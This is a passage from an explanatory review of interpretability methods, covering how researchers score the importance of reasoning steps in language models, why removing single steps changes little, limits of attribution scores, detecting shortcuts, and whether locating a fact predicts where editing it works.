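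Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. These heads attended most to sentences that make plans, express doubt or check earlier work, and very little to calculations. Plans and doubts also ranked above calculations under resampling, whereas calculations ranked highest under the older test.

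In their third method, the researchers kept the text the same but blocked attention to one sentence in every head and layer, then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. They wanted to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, but the sentences in between also lose access to the blocked sentence, so their hidden states change and can pass on an indirect effect.

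To compare the methods, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure effects on later sentences as well. For example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, which began the count, by 0.39. The table gives the average rank correlations between the methods' scores within a chain.

| Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
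| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 |

The methods agree more than chance would explain, and the correlation between blocking and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. But a rank correlation of 0.20 means that two rankings put only about 57% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Random variation in the resampled texts lowers the agreement, and the methods measure partly different effects. Still, people using different methods could easily pick out different sentences. The comparison also measured effects on later sentences, so it does not show how well the methods agree about the final answer.

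Removing receiver heads hurt accuracy somewhat more than removing other heads from the same layers. The model solved 64.1% of a set of problems with all 1,920 of its heads. With 512 heads removed, it solved 27.7% if they were receiver heads and 37.3% if they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart. The result with 512 heads removed is some evidence that receiver heads matter to reasoning, but it doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

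Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, compared receiver heads in two models that read the same 128 chains, written by one of the models. The rankings of sentences by the two models' receiver heads had a correlation of 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.67 on another. That is about three times the correlation between receiver heads and either intervention in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment. Both models' heads may respond to the same kinds of sentence, or to something simpler, such as a sentence's position, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge affects the scores.

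### A linear model of one chain

Resampling requires a hundred continuations for every sentence. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which only runs the model on text that already exists. It divides the prompt into units *x* and the response into units *y*, usually sentences or steps, and models how probable each unit is when others are present or absent:

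$$\log P(y_t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + c_t + u_t$$

The left side is the average log probability of the tokens in unit *y*ₜ, exactly as the model wrote them. Each 𝕀 is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it is absent, *c* is a constant, and *u* is the linear model's error. The coefficients *α* and *β* are the importance scores.

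The researchers estimate them by removing each unit in turn, running the model on the remaining text and fitting the equation by linear regression. Without an optional penalty on large coefficients, the regression has an exact solution, and each score is the fall in log probability when one unit is missing. If a sentence has an average log probability of −0.2 in the full text and −1.7 without unit 3, unit 3 gets a score of 1.5 for that sentence. The linear model adds information beyond these differences only when several units are removed at once. Also removing random pairs of units improved the results by about 1% at most.

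Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. They removed the units that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how much the log probability of later units fell. The table shows how much larger the average fall was with AttriCoT's ranking, giving the range across four reasoning models.

| Benchmark | Gain over *Thought Anchors* |
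|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −0.2% to 4% |

AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but the test favours it. Both AttriCoT's scores and the test measure how much log probability falls after a removal. The *Thought Anchors* method instead measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens, including tokens the model did not write.

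Models were much less accurate than AttriCoT at identifying which of their own reasoning steps mattered. When Wei and colleagues asked models to rank the units in their own reasoning on GSM8K problems, the rankings from the best prompt scored between 40% and 54% of AttriCoT's score.

AttriCoT's scores also suggest that the prompt matters most to the first steps, less as later steps build on earlier ones, and more again in the second half of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues interpret the later rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet tested this interpretation.

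### One fixed text or many possible texts

Some of these methods measure how one part of a finished text depends on another, while resampling measures how the outcome depends on a sentence across the texts the model might have written.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | Nothing | The whole text |
| Blocking attention | Access to one sentence | The whole text |
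| AttriCoT | Removes one unit | All the other units |
| Resampling | One sentence and everything after it | The text before it |

The base-16 problem shows how far the results can differ. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting to decimal. If we delete that sentence and keep the rest of the text fixed, the later sentences still contain the conversion and the answer of 19, so the proposal would matter little to the final answer. But if the model has to continue from that point without the proposal, it is much less likely to do the conversion at all.

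A calculation can show the opposite pattern. In sentence 23, the model works out that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216. If it rewrote that sentence, it would almost certainly give the same product, so resampling would leave very little to compare. But deleting the sentence from the fixed text should make the later addition that starts with 393,216 less probable. This may be why plans score higher than calculations under resampling.

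A test of whether one written step supports the next has to keep the text fixed. To find out what led a model to a wrong answer, researchers need to resample the text instead, because an early decision can determine the answer even if the answer no longer depends on it once the rest of the text is written.

The same distinction applies to pictures. The image swaps changed the picture but kept the old reasoning, so they tested how much the rest of the response depended on the picture once that reasoning was written. A model that fails this test may still have relied heavily on the original picture when it wrote its first observations.

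### Why removing one step changes so little

Removing a single reasoning step usually leaves the answer correct. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, collected correct solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models on two benchmarks. They deleted one step at a time and had a model answer using the remaining steps. In every combination of model and benchmark, at most 8.9% of the steps were critical, meaning that removing one made the answer wrong.

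They also cut the chains short and found that models could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of their steps, on average. This estimate is generous because it uses the earliest point at which the model gives the right answer, even if it would answer wrongly a few steps later. Zhai and colleagues attribute the extra length to training that rewards correct answers without penalizing extra steps.

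In six of the eight combinations, at least half of the chains needed only their opening step. An opening step is unlikely to contain the solution, so the model probably did not need the written reasoning in many of these cases. Attribution over text cannot cover reasoning that a model does not write down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. The limit has risen from problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes to problems that would take about 40.

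Reasoning chains contain redundant steps even when the model needs to reason. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They first removed any step that gave away the answer on its own, and everything after the point where the chain was sufficient to reach the answer. They then deleted more steps as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. Across five models and two benchmarks, the final steps made up 18% to 31% of the chain left after the first removals.

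The steps an answer depends on are hard to identify by reading. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, used only the text to choose which steps to delete, 31% to 43% of them remained. Deleting steps in random order removed more, leaving 22% to 33%. A classifier trained on the reasoning model's activations told important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, while Gemini was right at most 60% of the time and chance would give 50%. The labels for this test came from the reasoning model's own gradients, which may have favoured the classifier, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a check.

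The base-16 chain shows how redundancy arises. The model reaches 419,430 in sentence 32, repeats it in the next sentence, and later recalculates it from the beginning. If sentence 32 were deleted, the number would still appear in several other places.

Leave-one-out scores can therefore be close to zero for every step of a chain that the model uses, just as they can be for two identical street signs. If a chain derives the answer in two ways and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the answer, so both score zero. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a model has *k* independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. This limit applies only if the lines share no steps, because a step that they all share could still be critical.

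AttriCoT's linear model would give both A and B a score of 0 if it used only single removals. If it used all four combinations of A and B present or absent, it would give each a more sensible score of 0.5. But the version that also removes random pairs would rarely remove A and B together, because for a text of 100 units it tries only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 2%. Deleting related steps together is more informative. Fan and colleagues did this with the statements that carried evidence for an old answer.

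Measured redundancy also depends on the difficulty of the problem and the size of the deleted unit. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), it fell from 58% on easy problems to 34% on hard ones. It was 51% when the researchers deleted sentences and 33% when they deleted paragraphs. Zhai and colleagues also found less redundancy on harder problems, though even at the hardest level models could do without 46% to 85% of their steps. A finding that most steps are unnecessary may therefore reflect the problems and the choice of unit as much as the model.

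Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, describe why both kinds of test can miss an important step. After a deletion, later steps may still carry its result, and after resampling, the model may reach the same result another way. They avoid both problems by changing the model instead of the text. For each step, they train a copy of the model to make that step improbable. They then take the answer *a* that the original model would give just before the step, after the text *h*, and measure how far its average log probability per token *ℓ* changes in the copy:

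$$c = \big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a \mid h) - \ell_{\text{copy}}(a \mid h)\,\big|$$

Unlearning a high-scoring step changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning a low-scoring one, even after allowing for normal variation between runs. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. But unlearning a step such as 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 might also weaken the model's multiplication in general, which only other multiplication problems would reveal. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so a high-scoring step could make the answer either more or less likely.

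## What evidence each claim about mechanism requires

A heat map can be accurate and still be weak evidence for the conclusion someone draws from it. Suppose a map shows a model attending to a street sign. The map supports the claim that the model got the street's name from the sign only if the model would probably have attended elsewhere had the claim been false.

### Reverse inference

Brain imaging researchers have the same problem. A scan shows which regions are active during a task, and researchers often infer from this which mental process a person is using. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. Researchers usually argue that because earlier studies found area Z active when people used process X, and Z is active now, the people in the scanner must be using X. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The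 conclusion would follow only if nothing except X activated Z.

The observation still counts for something, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, which many researchers associate with language. He searched a database of 3,222 comparisons from brain-imaging papers. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If the probability that a person is processing language starts at 50%, activity in the area raises it to 69%. If it starts at 20%, activity raises it only to 36%. Smaller regions were more selective. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds of language by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide.

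The same calculation works for attention maps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attends to the sign in 80% of the photographs where it takes the name from the sign, and in 78% of those where it takes the name from a shopfront, because a street sign draws attention either way. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, seeing attention on the sign raises the probability that the model took the name from the sign from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.78), or 50.6%.

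Now suppose someone changes the lettering and checks whether the answer changes to match. When the model uses the sign, the answer matches in 85% of cases rather than all of them, because the model sometimes misreads the new name. When the model had used the shopfront, the answer still matches in 10% of cases, perhaps because the new lettering is easier to notice. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a matching answer raises the probability that the model uses the sign to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.10), or 89.5%. The swap test is much better evidence because it rarely gives the expected result when the hypothesis is false. Someone who has only a heat-map doesn't know how often the same map would appear if the hypothesis were false.

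*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that attribution scores, classifiers trained on activations and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative account of what the network computes.

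### The minimum test for each claim

The alternative to rule out depends on the claim. The table uses the street sign as its example.

| Claim | Minimum test | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: a head attends to the sign | Measure its attention while the model names the street | Repeat with a question about something else | Whether the answer depends on the sign |
| Dependence: the answer depends on the lettering | Change the lettering and ask again | Change other text of about the same size | How the name reaches the answer |
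| Route: certain heads carry the name | Copy their outputs from a run with different lettering | Copy the outputs of many random sets of heads from the same layers | Whether there are other routes, and what the heads do with the name |
| Operation: the model transcribes the letters | Use signs for which rival operations predict different answers | Use a sign for which they all predict the same answer | Whether the model does the same with other signs |

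The order of the rows roughly follows a distinction that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, between evidence of association, evidence from interventions, and evidence about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence of one kind does not establish a claim that requires the next kind. If activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal, but it may not be where the model computes whether to refuse. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

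A claim about where a model looks is a claim of association, and it needs a control. For an attention head, the control is to test it on other questions, because if it attends to the sign for every question, its attention is little evidence of how the model answers a particular one. Kadir and Sonntag recommend reporting the question, tokens and images used to find such heads, since different choices turn up different heads. For a saliency map, the control is to check whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomized.

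Testing whether an answer depends on the content at a location requires changing that content and nothing else. If the answer stays the same, the model may just have found the name somewhere else. If new lettering changes the answer in 85% of photographs, that supports a claim about the whole set, but finding out whether the answer for a particular photograph depended on its sign requires changing that sign and running the model again.

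Researchers sometimes support a claim about route by training a classifier to recover the name from a model's hidden states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not enough because a network can represent information it doesn't use. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Copying the heads' outputs from another run tests whether the information affects the answer. Kadir and Sonntag suggest matching the random heads by how much they attend to the image, as well as by layer.

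Masking the heads shows whether the model depends on them, but other parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing head. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disturbs other regions needed for singing, so the immediate effect overstates what the silenced region contributes. A masking experiment likewise measures both the loss of the heads and the rest of the network's response to it.

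Even after a test confirms the route information takes through a model, the model could be performing any of several operations along it. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they propose and derive predictions from it, including what should not change. If certain heads transcribe letters, changing their outputs should alter the name the model gives but not its answer about the sign's colour. The patching experiment with letters in shapes met this standard, because a head that matched shapes would give a different letter for each of three changes.

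### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores cannot in general replace these tests of dependence when the method that produces them has two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are several baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which applies the averaging rule from economics.

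The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The input in question can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large networks with rectified units satisfy this.

A function of one input shows the idea. Suppose the input is *x* = 1, the baseline is 0, and someone wants to know how the output *f* changes when *x* moves between 0.8 and 1.2. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at *f*(1) − *f*(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. Here are four functions made of straight lines between the points shown:

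| Function | *f*(0) | *f*(0.8) | *f*(1) | *f*(1.2) | Near *x* = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Rises | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Falls | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flat | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flat | 1 |

A score of 0 is compatible with all three kinds of local behaviour, and a flat function can have a score of 0 or 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Linearity extends this result to models with many inputs. If a model depends on only one input, that input gets the same score as in the one-input case.

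Now suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether an input affects the output locally. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models where the input has no effect, and sensitivity its lowest chance among models where it has a particular effect. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

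This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image test treated each pixel as a separate input, which is a harder test than asking about a whole street sign.

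The theorem does not cover attention weights, plain gradients or leave-one-out scores, because they are not complete. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but none of these methods comes with a guarantee about changes as large as new lettering.

The constructive half of the paper is that a precise question can be answered by running the model. To find out whether an output responds to an input, someone can try random values of that input and see whether the output changes. A model that ignores the input never gives a false alarm. If the output changes for a share *q* of the values, *n* random trials detect this with probability

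$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.4, five trials have a 92% chance of success. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 trials to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. Replacing "Mill Lane" with "Oak Street" takes a single run because it tests one specific change rather than every possible small one.

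*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and taxes in the bank example. If two equally good models rank income and taxes in opposite orders, a single ranking for both models must be wrong about one model unless it leaves the pair unranked. The program Lean has checked the proof. A ranking can therefore be faithful to one model without being a stable fact about the data.

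### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A swap test requires knowing what to swap. The source tag on the horse pictures suggests that a map can help identify it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how often this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. When they added the same feature to other pictures, the networks trained on these sets chose that class more than 85% of the time, while networks that had learned no shortcut chose it less than 10% of the time.

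The researchers drew maps for pictures that contained the tag and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table shows how similar they were (SSIM, where 1 means identical) for networks that used the tag and networks that did not.

| Method | Hand X-rays: uses the tag, ignores it | Dog breeds: uses the tag, ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.76 |
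| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, maps from networks without a shortcut looked almost as much like evidence of one as maps from networks that had it. With plain gradients, the maps from networks without a shortcut looked slightly more like evidence of one. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, but those areas would not explain why the two kinds of network are so hard to tell apart. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when it was present in the picture.

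Adebayo and colleagues also examined maps for pictures without the shortcut, to represent a user who doesn't know about it, and they conclude that these maps do not reveal the problem. This is expected for the tag, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The horse classifier was an easier case because many of the horse pictures contained the tag. Someone looking for unknown shortcuts should therefore inspect maps for many varied pictures, but even then should not expect to find a shortcut that has no clear location, such as blur.

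In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. People who saw the maps still gave a median rating of 3 after being warned about shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and a method that scores named concepts, which requires someone to name the shortcut in advance.

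*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This can show that the explanations contain relevant information, but someone with one suspect model usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the place where a test shows a model carries a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and located each one by causal tracing, which meant adding noise to the words for the subject and restoring internal states in a few neighbouring layers at a time. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights in one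 layer so that the model would, for example, say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

Edits were no more successful in layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But across three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

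Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information from several others. Perhaps tracing finds where a model carries a fact, while editing finds where a change will have the desired effect. If so, their result does not show that tracing located the facts wrongly.

So a successful edit is not good evidence of location either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made a language model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the simple edit favoured the chosen heads because it relied on the same activation statistics used to select them. When Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets did about as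 well as retraining without restricting the changes to particular heads. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that worked equally well, none of which had stood out in the original search.

More recent results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes attempts to correct AI agents' failures by retraining only the layers that tests had identified as important. This worked better than the default in all three repetitions with a Qwen model, but failed in three other model families. The located layer can also depend on the wording of a prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or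 20. Anyone editing a model therefore has to compare several places directly, including random ones.

### Testing one claim about the street sign

Suppose someone claims that a model answered "Mill Lane" by transcribing the letters on the sign. All the results in this example are invented.

An attention map shows that a group of heads gives the sign 30% of its attention when the question is about the street's name and 4% when it is about the weather, so the heads respond to the question. The model could still have taken the name from Mill Lane Bakery rather than from the sign.

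The researchers change the sign to "Oak Street" and leave the bakery alone. The model answers "Oak Street". When they restore the sign and change the bakery's name, the answer remains "Mill Lane", so the answer depends on the sign's lettering. If the model had answered "Mill Lane" both times, the researchers would have had to change both texts together.

To test whether the heads carry the name, the researchers copy the heads' outputs from the "Oak Street" run into the original run. Across 200 photographs with similar changes, this switches the answer to the new name 70% of the time, compared with at most 3% for any of 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. This shows that the heads can carry the name. But when the researchers stop them from attending to the image, the model still answers "Mill Lane" for this photograph, so the name must also reach the answer by another route.

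None of this shows that the model transcribed the letters instead of recognising the whole sign or completing a familiar beginning. Two invented names separate these possibilities:

| Operation | Sign reads "Mill Lorp" | Sign reads "Nill Lane" | Sign reads "Oak Street" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the letters | Mill Lorp | Nill Lane | Oak Street |
| Recognising the whole sign | Mill Lane | Mill Lane | Oak Street |
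| Completing a familiar beginning | Mill Lane | Nill Lane | Oak Street |

"Oak Street" is the control. If the model misread it too, the problem would probably be the edited picture. In this example, the model reads all three signs correctly, so it can transcribe letters.

But the model might transcribe only unfamiliar names and recognise "Mill Lane" without transcribing it. To test this, the researchers paint out the bakery's name and look for heads the model needs to read "Mill Lorp". They then mask those heads and show the model the original sign. If it still answers "Mill Lane", it can name that sign without the heads it needs to transcribe an unfamiliar one.
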